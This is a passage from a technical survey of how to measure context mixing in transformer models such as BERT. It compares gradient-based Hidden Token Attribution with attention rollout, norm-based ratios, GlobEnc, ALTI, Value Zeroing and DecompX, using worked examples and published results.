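The vector would then hold 100 per cent of the information about every token, regardless of the tokens' contribution shares, so a self-share of 10.7 per cent can't be a share of information in this sense.

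Researchers disagree about what injectivity means for interpretability. Nikolaou and colleagues think it gives a sound basis for probing, which trains a classifier to read some property from hidden vectors. They argue that when a probe fails, the information is still in the vectors. Pimentel and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite. They argue that if the vectors always contain everything in the sentence, we can learn something about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the vectors. I find the second argument more convincing, because injectivity shows only that a later layer could use a token, not that any layer does.

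It is more useful to ask how easily an observer can extract the token. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to a class of observers, such as all linear classifiers. Processing cannot increase ordinary mutual information, but it can increase usable information by putting a property into a form that the observer can read. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes how a vector can encode a property so nonlinearly that the total information is high but the usable information is low.

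Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show the difference between the two kinds. In theory, a BERT vector can't contain less information about a word's part of speech than a fixed vector for the word alone. But in Turkish, their best probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector. The information was presumably in the BERT vectors, but the probe could not learn to extract it from the available data.

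*Conditional probing* (2021) trains one probe on a baseline together with the hidden vector, and another on the baseline together with zeros. The difference in their performance measures the usable information that the hidden vector adds to the baseline. To test whether the hidden vector for "bank" carries information about "flooded", we can use the input embedding of "bank" as the baseline, so that the probe gets no credit for guessing "flooded" from "bank" alone.

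### Ten per cent of how many tokens?

In a text of 58 tokens, an equal share is 1.7 per cent, so a self-share of 10.7 per cent is about six times as large. The table varies the length of the text and how the context is added up. All the other tokens have equal shares, and the token's own norm stays at 6.8 times the norm of each of the others.

| Tokens in text | HTA (sum of norms) | Sum of squared norms | Norm of the combined context |
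|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 40.6% | 82.3% | 68.4% |
| 58 | 10.7% | 45.0% | 47.5% |
| 512 | 1.3% | 8.4% | 23.2% |

The squared version of the share has the clearest interpretation. If every input embedding changes by a small, independent random amount of the same average size, a token's share is the fraction of the hidden vector's expected squared change that comes from that token.

The last column treats the context as a single block and assumes that its parts are perpendicular, so 57 equal parts have a combined norm of $\sqrt{57}$ times one part. Norm-based mixing ratios also measure the context as a block. HTA instead adds the norms as if all the effects pointed in the same direction, which gives the largest possible estimate of the context's size.

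The squared self-shares of 45.0 and 47.5 per cent are upper limits when the self-share is 10.7 per cent, because they assume that all context tokens contribute equally. If just five tokens supplied all of the context in equal parts, the squared self-share would be 7 per cent. The conclusion that BERT mixes tokens strongly therefore holds under both formulas, but the figure of "nine-tenths context" depends on which one is used.

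Dividing by the equal share, as in the table, does not correct for length, as BERT's results on CoLA show. Texts there average 11 tokens. If the ratio of 6.8 were the same in short sentences, the self-share on CoLA would be about 41 per cent, but Brunner and colleagues describe it as only slightly larger than on the paraphrase corpus. The softmax may explain this, because it makes attention weights add up to 1 however long the text is, so each context token tends to receive more weight in a short sentence. A self-share of 12 per cent would be 7 times the equal share with 58 tokens, but only 1.3 times with 11.

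The self-share is best reported with the text length and the equal share. Equal shares in the paraphrase corpus range from 1.1 to 3.8 per cent, so any ratio to the equal share should be computed for each text before taking a median.

The effective number of contributors adds information about how concentrated the shares are:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i c_i^2} .$$

The effective number of tokens, $1/\sum_i s_i^2$ for shares $s_i$, equals $n$ when all $n$ tokens have the same share and 1 when a single token has the entire share. With a self-share of 10.7 per cent and the rest split equally among 57 context tokens, it is about 39. If the rest is split equally among only five context tokens, it falls to about 6, with the same self-share.

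The raw norms are also worth reporting, because a token's share can fall from one layer to the next while its own norm rises, if the other tokens' norms rise faster. BERT's falling self-shares therefore don't show that its vectors become less sensitive to their own tokens.

### A few very large coordinates

Frobenius shares depend on how each hidden coordinate is scaled, although rotating the hidden space leaves them unchanged. For example, we can multiply one coordinate's scale and shift in BERT's final normalisation by 100 and divide the output weights applied to that coordinate by 100. This can change the shares a great deal without changing the model's predictions.

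For example, suppose the own token's Jacobian is the identity matrix, and another token affects only the stretched coordinate, with a derivative of 1 before stretching. Stretching raises the other token's share from 3.5 per cent (norms of $1$ against $\sqrt{768}$) to 49 per cent ($100$ against $\sqrt{767 + 100^2}$).

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà cite several studies that found dimensions with disproportionately large values in trained models. They point out that an $L_2$ norm gives these dimensions extra weight because it squares every entry. They work with the parts of a vector instead of derivatives, and measure how far each part is from the whole vector using the $L_1$ distance, which adds up absolute differences and is less sensitive to large coordinates.

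Switching to absolute values reduces the problem for Jacobians but doesn't remove it. In the example, the other token's share would rise from 0.1 to 10.3 per cent. It is more reliable to divide each row of the Jacobian by the standard deviation of the corresponding hidden coordinate over many texts, because stretching a coordinate then has no effect on the shares.

Standardising gives a coordinate that hardly varies the same weight as one that varies a lot, even though the model may make little use of the first. I would compute the shares with and without standardising. If the two sets differ considerably, a few coordinates probably dominate the unstandardised result.

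### Tokens that matter but have almost no gradient

A token can decide where an attention head looks and still have a tiny derivative. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens with values 1 and 0, and its output is

$$o = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}},$$

where $s$ is the difference between their scores. The word "not" adds 10 to $s$ and everything else adds −5, so $s = 5$ and the output is 0.993. Without "not", $s$ would be −5 and the output 0.007. But the derivative at $s = 5$ is only 0.0066, which predicts that removing "not" would lower the output by 0.07. The actual drop is 0.99, about fifteen times as much.

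At $s = 0$, where the head weights the two tokens equally, the derivative is 0.25, or 38 times as large. A share can therefore be high because the network is close to switching between two tokens, and low because nearly all the attention weight is already on one.

HTA measures sensitivity, and the head is insensitive to small changes in "not". But most readers of a share want to know what would happen if the word were removed.

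Saturation seldom reduces a token's share of a full hidden vector to zero, because the token usually affects the vector through other paths too. This makes saturation harder to notice. The best check is to replace the token, measure how far the hidden vector moves, and compare this with the movement the Jacobian predicts. Integrated gradients can also reveal a saturated token.

### Small steps that match no word

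A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes to a token's embedding, but tokens are discrete, so the changed embedding matches no real word. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* notes that an arbitrary input generated to match a model's output is generally not guaranteed to resemble the original input. Directions that strongly affect a hidden vector may therefore have little to do with real words.

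Gradients in embedding space still carry information about words. Nikolaou and colleagues used them to decide which tokens their recovery algorithm should try first. On GPT-2 Small, this reduced the average time per prompt from 3,890 seconds with a random order to 28 seconds. On a Llama 3.1 8B model with 4-bit weights, the algorithm tried an average of 0.21 per cent of the vocabulary, or roughly 270 of 128,255 tokens, before finding the right one. HardPrompts, which also uses gradients but only searches for an approximate match, recovered none of the GPT-2 prompts. The gradient seems to be useful for finding real tokens as long as the algorithm checks each candidate against the model. This evidence is indirect, because the algorithm follows gradients over several steps and searches only for the token at the vector's own position.

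A cheap improvement is to give more weight to directions in which real words differ. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of the vocabulary's embeddings, we can replace $\|J_i\|_F$ with

$$\left\| J_i\, C^{1/2} \right\|_F .$$

Random steps then have the same typical size and directions as differences between words. The result is still based on a derivative, so it doesn't help with saturation.

Replacing tokens with real alternatives solves both problems. For each position, we choose several plausible substitutes, run the model on each edited text, and average how far the hidden vector moves. Dividing this average by the total over all positions gives a replacement share. With 20 substitutes for each of 58 tokens, this takes 1,160 forward passes and covers every position and layer, while an exact Jacobian map takes 44,544 forward-mode passes.

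The results depend on the choice of substitute. Replacing "bank" with "shore" tests a small change of meaning. Replacing it with "seven" produces a sentence unlike most of the training data, as does masking or deleting the word. A masked language model is a convenient source of substitutes that fit the sentence.

### The missing sign

A norm doesn't show whether a token's contribution points along the hidden vector or against it. Suppose the attention weights are fixed, token 1 contributes $(-0.4, -0.4)$ to a hidden vector and token 3 contributes $(2.8, 0)$. The vector is their sum, $e = (2.4, -0.4)$. Measured by norm, token 1 has a share of 17 per cent, even though its first component cancels part of token 3's.

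If the parts $p_i$ add up to the vector, as they do (apart from biases) with frozen weights and scales, we can give each token a signed share:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i \cdot e}{\|e\|^2} .$$

These shares add up to 100 per cent. Here token 1 gets −14 per cent and token 3 gets 114 per cent, so the cancellation is visible.

A high signed share can be misleading in a transformer because hidden vectors tend to point in similar directions. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà report that the cosine between randomly chosen token vectors is often close to 1. A token can therefore get a high signed share by contributing to a direction that all the vectors have in common. Projecting the parts onto $e - \mu$, where $\mu$ is the average hidden vector in that layer, shows which tokens make this vector different from the others.

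Plain Jacobians don't split a contextual embedding into contributions that add up to it, so they provide no signed shares that could reveal cancellation between tokens. We can detect cancellation by applying the same small change to two input embeddings at once and comparing the result with the effects of changing each one alone.

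## Checking shares against other measures of mixing

Several measures of context mixing don't use derivatives. Some use the attention weights and hidden vectors from an ordinary forward pass, and others measure what changes when part of a token's input is removed. Most score pairs of positions within each layer and then combine the scores across layers.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout uses nothing but attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, compute it as follows:

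1. Average the attention matrices of all heads in each layer to get $A^l$.
2. Give the residual connection a fixed weight of one half: $\hat A^l = 0.5\,A^l + 0.5\,I$.
3. Multiply the matrices from the first layer up to layer $l$: $R^l = \hat A^l \hat A^{l-1} \cdots \hat A^1$.

The entry of $R^l$ for position $j$ and token $i$ is found by multiplying the weights along each route from $i$ to $j$ and summing over all routes. Every row sums to 1, so the entries look like contribution shares. For "The bank flooded", rollout gives shares of 16, 62 and 22 per cent for position 2 after two layers, exactly matching the shares in the simplified network. They match because the simplified network's values equal the incoming vectors and its residual connection carries as much as its attention. Rollout assumes both conditions, and neither holds in trained networks.

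Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer encoder that they trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They mainly compared it with blank-out, which replaces one token at a time with an "unknown" marker and records the change in the probability of the correct class. At the last layer, the rank correlation with blank-out was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention. The correlation with input gradients was 0.54 for rollout and 0.46 for raw attention.

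Rollout's advantage over raw attention nearly disappeared in a pretrained DistilBERT model fine-tuned for sentiment, where its correlation with input gradients was 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw attention. The gradient scores may be partly responsible for these low correlations. According to Modarressi and colleagues, these scores were sums over the gradient's coordinates, and positive and negative coordinates can cancel.

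In causal decoders, the mask biases rollout towards early tokens, so Abnar and Zuidema recommend normalising for the number of positions each token can attend to. *AtMan* (2023) tried rollout on generative decoders and found large artefacts at the last two image patches, possibly because of the mask. On the question-answering dataset SQuAD, rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own attention-manipulation method.

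The fixed half-weight is still in use. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to a vision transformer and notes that rollout gives the same map whichever class scores highest. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) takes the safer reading of "influence" in rollout, as propagation through attention rather than how hidden states actually evolve.

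### Norms of transformed vectors

An attention weight measures how much of a value vector a head uses, but not how long the vector is. Suppose a head gives weight 0.8 to a marker whose transformed vector has length 0.1, and weight 0.2 to a word whose transformed vector has length 2. The weighted vectors have lengths 0.08 and 0.4, so the marker supplies 17 per cent of the sum of the two lengths despite receiving 80 per cent of the attention.

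*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore measures the length of the weighted, transformed vector. Let $f^h(e_j)$ be the value vector at position $j$ in head $h$, after the output matrix projects it back to the model's full width. The part that position $j$ adds at position $i$ is

$$p_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_h a_{ij}^h\, f^h(e_j),$$

and its score is $\|p_{i \leftarrow j}\|$. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended this to the whole attention block. They add $e_i$ to the position's own part to represent the residual connection. If $y_i$ is the sum that enters layer normalisation, each part becomes

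$$\tilde p_{i \leftarrow j} = \gamma \odot \frac{p_{i \leftarrow j} - m(p_{i \leftarrow j})}{s(y_i)},$$

where $m$ is the mean of a vector's coordinates and $s$ their standard deviation. All parts share the same divisor, so they add up to the block's output, apart from biases. This is the frozen variant of Jacobian times input, applied to a single attention block.

To summarise a position in one number, Kobayashi and colleagues compare the combined context with the position's own part:

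$$r_i = \frac{\big\|\sum_{j \ne i} \tilde p_{i \leftarrow j}\big\|}{\big\|\sum_{j \ne i} \tilde p_{i \leftarrow j}\big\| + \big\|\tilde p_{i \leftarrow i}\big\|} .$$

They computed this mixing ratio for BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages and compared it with simpler versions.

| What the ratio includes | Mean mixing ratio |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
| Norms of the transformed vectors | 85.2% |
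| Attention weights with a fixed half-weight for the residual | 48.6% |
| Norms with the actual residual | 22.3% |
| Norms with the residual and layer normalisation | 18.8% |

The attention block therefore mixes far less than rollout assumes, partly because the value and output matrices shrink a typical vector to about 0.88 of its length in BERT-base. Heads also often give large weights to frequent tokens with short transformed vectors. Masked positions had a ratio of 19 to 30 per cent in the middle and later layers, against 15 to 20 per cent overall. Predicting a missing word requires context, so the higher ratio at these positions is a good sign that the measure reflects actual mixing.

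### Why Hidden Token Attribution finds more mixing

HTA attributes 89.3 per cent of the total to context after BERT's last layer, while Kobayashi and colleagues attribute 18.8 per cent to it. The two figures measure different things, and most of the gap comes from differences in depth and in how each method adds up the context.

The mixing ratio covers one attention block and counts the whole incoming vector as the position's own, even though that vector already contains context from the second layer onwards. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) raises the same objection, noting that the residual connection preserves a contextual embedding from the layer below, not the original word. Small amounts of mixing in each of twelve blocks can therefore add up to a lot.

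Depth can't explain the whole gap, because HTA already gives context 69.4 per cent after the first layer. How the effects are added matters more here. If 57 context tokens have equal, perpendicular effects, measuring their combined effect, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, instead of adding up their individual sizes reduces HTA's 69.4 per cent to 23.1 per cent.

The mixing ratio can be extended to twelve layers in the same way. Suppose every block combines the existing vector and new context in the ratio 81.2 to 18.8, and the new context is perpendicular to what is already there. The original part then keeps

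$$\frac{0.812^2}{0.812^2 + 0.188^2} = 94.9\%$$

of the squared length in each block, and 53.4 per cent after twelve. Converting back to norms gives a context ratio of 48.3 per cent.

| Context after | HTA, norms added | HTA, context as one block | Mixing ratio of 18.8% per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 69.4% | 23.1% | 18.8% |
| 12 layers | 89.3% | 52.5% | 48.3% |

The conflict largely disappears once both methods count context in the same way. The close match is partly luck, since the studies used different texts and the calculation assumes that the parts are perpendicular and that mixing is equal in every block. The HTA figures in the third column would be higher if a few context tokens dominated.

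The remaining difference is that gradient attribution uses a derivative, while the measure from Kobayashi and colleagues uses an actual value. They object that a gradient ignores the size of the input vector it multiplies. Their measure also holds the attention weights fixed and stops before the feed-forward block. The published averages don't show whether these differences raise or lower the measured mixing, but two comparisons on a single attention block would separate them. The first compares the plain Jacobian with one that holds attention and normalisation fixed, which isolates the effects that pass through them. The second compares the norm of this frozen Jacobian with the norm of its product with the input, which isolates the effect of the token's actual vector.

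Kobayashi and colleagues also cite BERT's high token identifiability as support for their low ratio. This is weak support, because a linear map can recover a token even when its share is small.

### GlobEnc and the choice of standard

GlobEnc, the method of Modarressi and colleagues, extends the norm-based scores to a whole encoder layer and to the whole model. It passes each part $\tilde p_{i \leftarrow j}$ through the layer's second normalisation as it did through the first, and omits the direct contribution of the feed-forward block. The norms of the resulting vectors form one matrix per layer. GlobEnc multiplies these matrices as rollout does, but without the half-weight, because the scores already include the residual connection.

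Modarressi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on three classification tasks and compared each method's scores for the final [CLS] vector with gradient × input scores for the correct class. The table gives the average rank correlations after combining all layers by rollout.

| Score within each layer | SST-2 (sentiment) | MNLI (inference) | HateXplain (hate speech) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, fixed residual | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
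| Attention, corrected residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Norms, no residual | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Norms with residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| GlobEnc (both normalisations) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Correcting the residual's weight helps even when the rest of the score is plain attention. Herasimchyk and colleagues found the same in decoders, where using an estimated residual weight brought rollout much closer to gradient shares.

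The collapse after adding only the first normalisation is more surprising, since that version describes the attention block more completely. Modarressi and colleagues found that the learned scales of the two normalisations have extreme values in opposite directions, and suggest that the two scales partly cancel. A measure that stops between the two normalisations gives too much weight to a few stretched coordinates. HTA could have the same problem if the target vector comes from the middle of a layer.

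Using gradients as the standard makes the argument circular. A correlation of 0.77 shows that GlobEnc ranks tokens similarly to gradient × input, but not that either ranking is right. If normalisation distorts gradient × input, as Ali and colleagues found, a method can score well by reproducing the distortion. GlobEnc's high correlation therefore doesn't validate gradient shares either.

Modarressi and colleagues also compared single layers with HTA × input. The version with only the first normalisation again agreed with it much less than the others did. This comparison bears more directly on mixing because both methods score hidden vectors, but it still treats a gradient method as the reference.

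### ALTI and deletion tests

ALTI, the method of Ferrando and colleagues, starts from the same parts as Kobayashi and colleagues but replaces their norms with distances. A part counts for more if it lies closer to the block's output $\tilde y_i$:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\!\big(0,\ \|\tilde y_i\|_1 - \|\tilde y_i - \tilde p_{i \leftarrow j}\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\!\big(0,\ \|\tilde y_i\|_1 - \|\tilde y_i - \tilde p_{i \leftarrow k}\|_1\big)} .$$

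The scores for each position add up to 1, and multiplying the layer matrices carries them back to the input tokens.

The distance takes direction into account. In the earlier example, the vector $(2.4, -0.4)$ was the sum of $(-0.4, -0.4)$ and $(2.8, 0)$, and the first part had a share of 17 per cent by norm but a signed share of −14 per cent. Its distance from the output is 2.8, the same as the output's own length, so ALTI gives it a share of zero. This avoids counting an opposing token as support, but it also hides the token's opposition.

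To test ALTI without a gradient standard, Ferrando and colleagues deleted the tokens that each method ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They averaged the drop over deletions of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the tokens, a score called comprehensiveness. Higher is better. The results for BERT were:

| Method | SST-2 | Yelp | IMDB | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
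| Attention rollout | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Gradient × input, $L_2$ norm | 0.199 | 0.081 | 0.197 | 0.279 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Integrated gradients, $L_2$ norm | 0.223 | 0.111 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.255 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

ALTI also did best or tied for best in the reverse test, sufficiency, which keeps only the highest-ranked tokens. A second table in the paper lists ALTI's Yelp score as 0.221 instead of 0.255, but ALTI leads with either value. On SST-2, GlobEnc scores below gradient × input, the method used as the standard for judging it in the earlier comparison.

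Most of ALTI's advantage over the norm-based scores comes from using distances. With the same parts and $L_2$ geometry, comprehensiveness on SST-2 was 0.300 for distances and 0.134 for norms. Switching the distances to $L_1$ raised comprehensiveness only to 0.317. Adding the second normalisation made almost no difference to the distance-based scores, although it had a large effect on the norm-based ones.

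Deleting tokens creates texts unlike those in training, and Ferrando and colleagues cite evidence that deletion tests favour methods that also perturb the input. Because these tests measure changes in the model's decision, they also provide little information about how much each token contributes to a hidden vector that the classifier barely uses.

### Value Zeroing

Value Zeroing measures mixing by intervening inside a layer. For each context position $j$, it sets the value vectors of that position to zero in every head, keeps the queries, keys and attention weights as they were, and recomputes the layer's output. The score is the cosine distance between the new and original vectors at position $i$:

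$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\!\big(e_i^{\neg j},\, e_i\big).$$

Dividing by the total over $j$ gives scores that sum to 1. Each intervention requires rerunning only one layer, so complete maps for a 58-token text and twelve layers take about as much computation as 58 forward passes.

The method includes the feed-forward block without approximating it. However, it leaves the residual connection intact, so setting $j = i$ removes only what a position draws from itself through attention. Its diagonal scores are therefore not comparable with HTA's self-shares. The method also misses a token's effect on where the heads attend, because the attention weights stay fixed.

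*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduces Value Zeroing and tests it on 4,276 sentences in which one cue word determines the form of a masked word. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". Half of the sentences were used for fine-tuning and the other half for evaluation. BERT predicted the correct form in 96 per cent of cases before fine-tuning and 99 per cent after.

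The first test measures how much of the masked position's score goes to the cue word. Value Zeroing gave the cue more weight across the layers than the other mixing measures did, while raw attention did worse than random scores. The gradient methods highlighted the cue only in the early layers.

The second test compared the weight on the cue word with how well trained probes could read singular or plural from the masked position's vector in each layer. Across the layers of the pretrained model, the rank correlation between the two was 0.65 for Value Zeroing, 0.52 for the norms of transformed vectors and −0.96 for gradient × input. The paper concludes that gradients can help explain decisions but are unsuitable for analysing single layers.

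This conclusion doesn't extend to HTA. The test uses gradients of the correct word's score with respect to the vectors in a given layer. Once the vector at the masked position encodes the cue's number, the score no longer depends on the vector at the cue's own position, so the gradient there should fall. The probes improve over the same layers for the same reason. Even a gradient method that worked perfectly should therefore produce a strong negative correlation. Testing HTA would require the Jacobian of the masked position's vector at a layer's output with respect to that layer's input.

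The third test combines each method's scores over all layers, using rollout for every method except the gradients, and compares the results with blank-out. Value Zeroing had rank correlations of 0.26 in the pretrained model and 0.31 in the fine-tuned one. ALTI had 0.17 and 0.19, and GlobEnc had −0.01 and −0.09. Value Zeroing did best, but even its correlations are low. Some of the loss in correlation may come from rollout rather than from the scores within each layer.

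The paper recommends using tasks with a known cue word, rather than gradients, as a standard, partly because different gradient methods often disagree. These tasks are better for checking whether a measure finds the relevant word, but they can't show whether the measured amount of mixing is right, since no one knows what share "pictures" should have.

### Carrying vectors through the layers

Rollout reduces every part to a single number before combining layers, which loses the part's direction. If one route brings $(1, 0)$ from a token to a position and another brings $(-1, 0)$, the token contributes nothing in total, but rollout would still add two positive scores.

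Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by carrying the vectors themselves from layer to layer, as the decomposition of Hong and colleagues does. In every layer, DecompX does the following:

1. It applies the attention weights and the value and output matrices to each token's parts separately, and adds the residual parts.
2. It normalises the parts with the shared divisor that Kobayashi and colleagues use.
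3. It sends the parts through the first matrix of the feed-forward block, multiplies each neuron's parts by the ratio of that neuron's output to its input, and applies the second matrix.
4. It adds the second residual connection and normalises again.

Biases don't come from any token, so DecompX divides each bias among the parts in proportion to the absolute value of each part's dot product with the bias, which makes the parts add up to the full vector. Finally, DecompX passes the parts of the [CLS] vector through the classifier to get each token's signed contribution to every class score. Modarressi and colleagues report that DecompX beat existing gradient-based and vector-based methods in standard faithfulness tests on several datasets.

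The rule for the feed-forward block can hide large effects. Suppose a neuron with the GELU activation receives 3 from token $a$ and −5 from token $b$. Its input is −2 and its output is −0.05, which the rule splits into 0.07 for $a$ and −0.11 for $b$. Both tokens receive almost no credit, even though the neuron would output 3.00 without $b$.

DecompX is also closer to gradient attribution than it looks. Apart from how it treats biases, it gives the same parts as multiplying Golden's detached Jacobian by the input embeddings. If DecompX agrees with the frozen Jacobian times input, the code is probably correct, but the agreement adds no evidence about mixing.

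### A translation test from 2026

In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) compare eight attribution methods by how much their scores help another model translate. They extract maps between source and target words from a trained translation model, then combine these maps with the attention scores of a new student model. The better the student translates, the more useful they consider the map.

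The student scored 25.8 BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, on German to English without a map. Multiplying its encoder's attention scores by the maps of the Marian-MT model gave these results:

| Source of the map | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Attention | 45.8 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.8 |
| Gradient × activation at the encoder's last layer | 37.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 |
| Gradient × input | 33.7 |
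| GradientSHAP | 29.1 |

With maps from mBART, a larger multilingual model, Value Zeroing scored highest at 51.4, and attention was second at 39.0. The ranking was similar for French and Arabic.

These gains don't show that attention is more faithful than gradients. Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the maps using the reference translation and also gave them to the student during testing, so a map could leak information about the answer. The student received the maps through its attention mechanism, which probably favours maps that already resemble attention. In a follow-up experiment that supports this explanation, the more easily a separate transformer could reproduce a method's maps, the more those maps helped the student. Adding the same maps to the attention between encoder and decoder rarely helped and often made the translations worse.

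The eight methods didn't include HTA, and the gradient methods again explained the predicted words rather than hidden vectors. Gradient × activation did better than gradient × input, even though the two differ only in which vectors the derivative is taken with respect to. This may be because the decoder uses the encoder's last vectors directly, so scores for those positions reflect what the decoder uses more closely than scores for the input tokens do.

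### Which measures to run together

A check on HTA shares should combine a derivative (such as HTA with the Frobenius norm), an additive decomposition (such as the frozen Jacobian times input, or DecompX) and an intervention (such as replacing tokens with plausible alternatives). All three can cover the same part of the network, from the input tokens to one contextual embedding. For a single layer, Value Zeroing can replace the token intervention, but comparisons with it should leave out the self-shares. Rollout with a fixed half-weight is a useful baseline that takes little compute, but its disagreement with HTA is weak evidence against HTA.

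Before comparing the results, it helps to add up the context in the same way for every method and to use the same texts, layer and normalisation point. Disagreements that remain then suggest particular causes:

| Disagreement | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| HTA high, additive part small | The token affects attention weights, or its embedding is small in the directions the network uses | Compare plain and frozen Jacobians |
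| Additive part large, HTA low | Saturation, so the token's part is large but small changes have little effect | Integrate the Jacobian from a baseline |
| Replacement changes the vector a lot, HTA and additive part both low | The token has fully redirected a head or switched off neurons | Recompute attention weights and activations after replacement |
| HTA high, replacement has little effect | The sensitive directions don't match differences between real words | Weight the Jacobian by the covariance of the vocabulary's embeddings |
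| Rollout of layer scores high, additive part small | Contributions along different routes cancel | Follow the vectors through each layer |
| Results change sharply when the target moves past a normalisation | A few stretched coordinates dominate | Standardise the hidden coordinates |

If HTA and the additive decomposition agree with each other but not with replacement, claims about what would happen if the word changed should be based on the replacement result. HTA is still the right measure for claims about small changes to the embedding, and the additive decomposition is still the right one for claims about what the vector is made of.

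## Using shares to read attention heads

Above the first layer, positions already hold mixtures of words, so a thick line from position 8 to position 3 in an attention map doesn't show how much of word 3 reaches position 8. Hidden Token Attribution can measure this if the target is the output of a single head.

Pascual and colleagues compute two sets of shares for the output $o_i$ of a head in layer $l$. The local shares use the Jacobian with respect to the vectors that enter the head, $\partial o_i / \partial e_j^{l-1}$, and the global shares use the Jacobian with respect to the input embeddings, $\partial o_i / \partial x_j$. One backward pass can compute both, because the head's output depends on the input embeddings only through the vectors that enter the head. In layer 1 the two sets are the same if the derivative is taken with respect to the input embeddings after BERT normalises them.

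The experiment used pretrained BERT-base without fine-tuning and 1,800 examples (63,456 tokens) from the MNLI development set. No example was longer than 64 tokens, the length of a value vector in BERT. Longer texts can have non-unique attention weights, a problem covered below. For each of the 144 heads, Pascual and colleagues correlated the attention weights with the shares at every position, then averaged the correlations.

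The local shares closely tracked the attention weights. The Pearson correlation was above 0.85 in 90 per cent of heads and above 0.7 in all but two, and the rank correlation was above 0.95 in 75 per cent. Pascual and colleagues treat this as a validation of HTA. They argue that attention is the only operation inside a head, so a good measure of mixing should reproduce the attention weights.

### The Jacobian of an attention head

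The derivative of a head shows why the two agree. Let $q_i = W_Q e_i$ be the query at position $i$ and $k_j = W_K e_j$ the key at position $j$. When the scores change slightly, the softmax changes each weight by

$$da_{ij} = a_{ij}\Big(ds_{ij} - \sum_k a_{ik}\, ds_{ik}\Big).$$

Substituting this into $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ gives

$$do_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,\big[\,W\,de_j + (v_j - o_i)\,ds_{ij}\,\big].$$

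For other positions, this gives the value and key terms already familiar from the single-layer derivative. The position's own vector also alters the query, which adds a third term:

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial e_m} = \underbrace{a_{im} W}_{\text{value}} + \underbrace{a_{im}\,(v_m - o_i)\, g_i^{\top}}_{\text{key}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{1}_{\{m=i\}}\, \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\, C_i W_Q}_{\text{query}},$$

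where $g_i = W_K^\top q_i / \sqrt{d_k}$ is the same for every token and $C_i = \sum_j a_{ij}(v_j - o_i)k_j^\top$ is the attention-weighted covariance of values and keys. Do and Thai derive the same decomposition in terms of the incoming vectors.

With the value term alone, the local shares would equal the attention weights, because the norm of $W$ cancels when we divide by the total. The key term also contains the factor $a_{im}$, so for every token except the position's own, the norm is $a_{im}$ times $\|W + (v_m - o_i)\,g_i^{\top}\|$. Only differences in the second factor can make these tokens' shares differ from their attention weights, and those differences must be large to affect the correlation much. For example, if the attention weights are 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and the second factor is twice as large for the tokens with weights 0.15 and 0.05 as for the other two, the shares are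 58, 25, 8 and 8 per cent, and their correlation with the attention weights is still 0.97.

The query term can cause a much bigger gap between share and attention weight, but only at the head's own position. Suppose a head at position 3 splits its attention evenly between tokens with values 1 and −1 and gives position 3 almost none. A small change $\delta$ in the vector at position 3 raises one score by $2\delta$ and lowers the other by $2\delta$. Without the key term, the derivatives are 0.5 for each attended token and 2 for position 3, so position 3 gets a local share of 67 per cent with almost no attention. This share reflects a real dependence, because the vector at position 3 determines which token the head attends to.

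Gradient attribution correlates imperfectly with attention because the attention weights themselves change when the input changes. Pascual and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the error of a first-order approximation, but the calculation has no such error because it uses the exact Jacobian and takes no finite step.

### What the local agreement validates

High agreement between attention weights and gradient shares follows almost directly from the formula. It shows that the key and query terms are small, or similar enough across tokens not to change the ranking. It is little evidence about shares over many layers, where residual connections, feed-forward blocks and normalisation also contribute and contributions along different routes can cancel.

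The comparison also can't detect a badly chosen norm. If we hold the attention weights fixed, the Frobenius and spectral norms both return those weights exactly, and so does the faulty gradient of the summed coordinates, unless the columns of $W$ sum to zero. But these choices can give very different shares over several layers.

Attention is a questionable reference, too, because the weights don't reflect the lengths of the value vectors. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, the length of a transformed value vector typically varied by 22 per cent around its mean within a BERT head. For the [SEP] markers, length and attention weight had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the markers tended to have short vectors where they received the most attention. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06. The value term of the Jacobian also leaves out these lengths, since it multiplies every weight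 by the same $W$, so it will agree with attention about [SEP].

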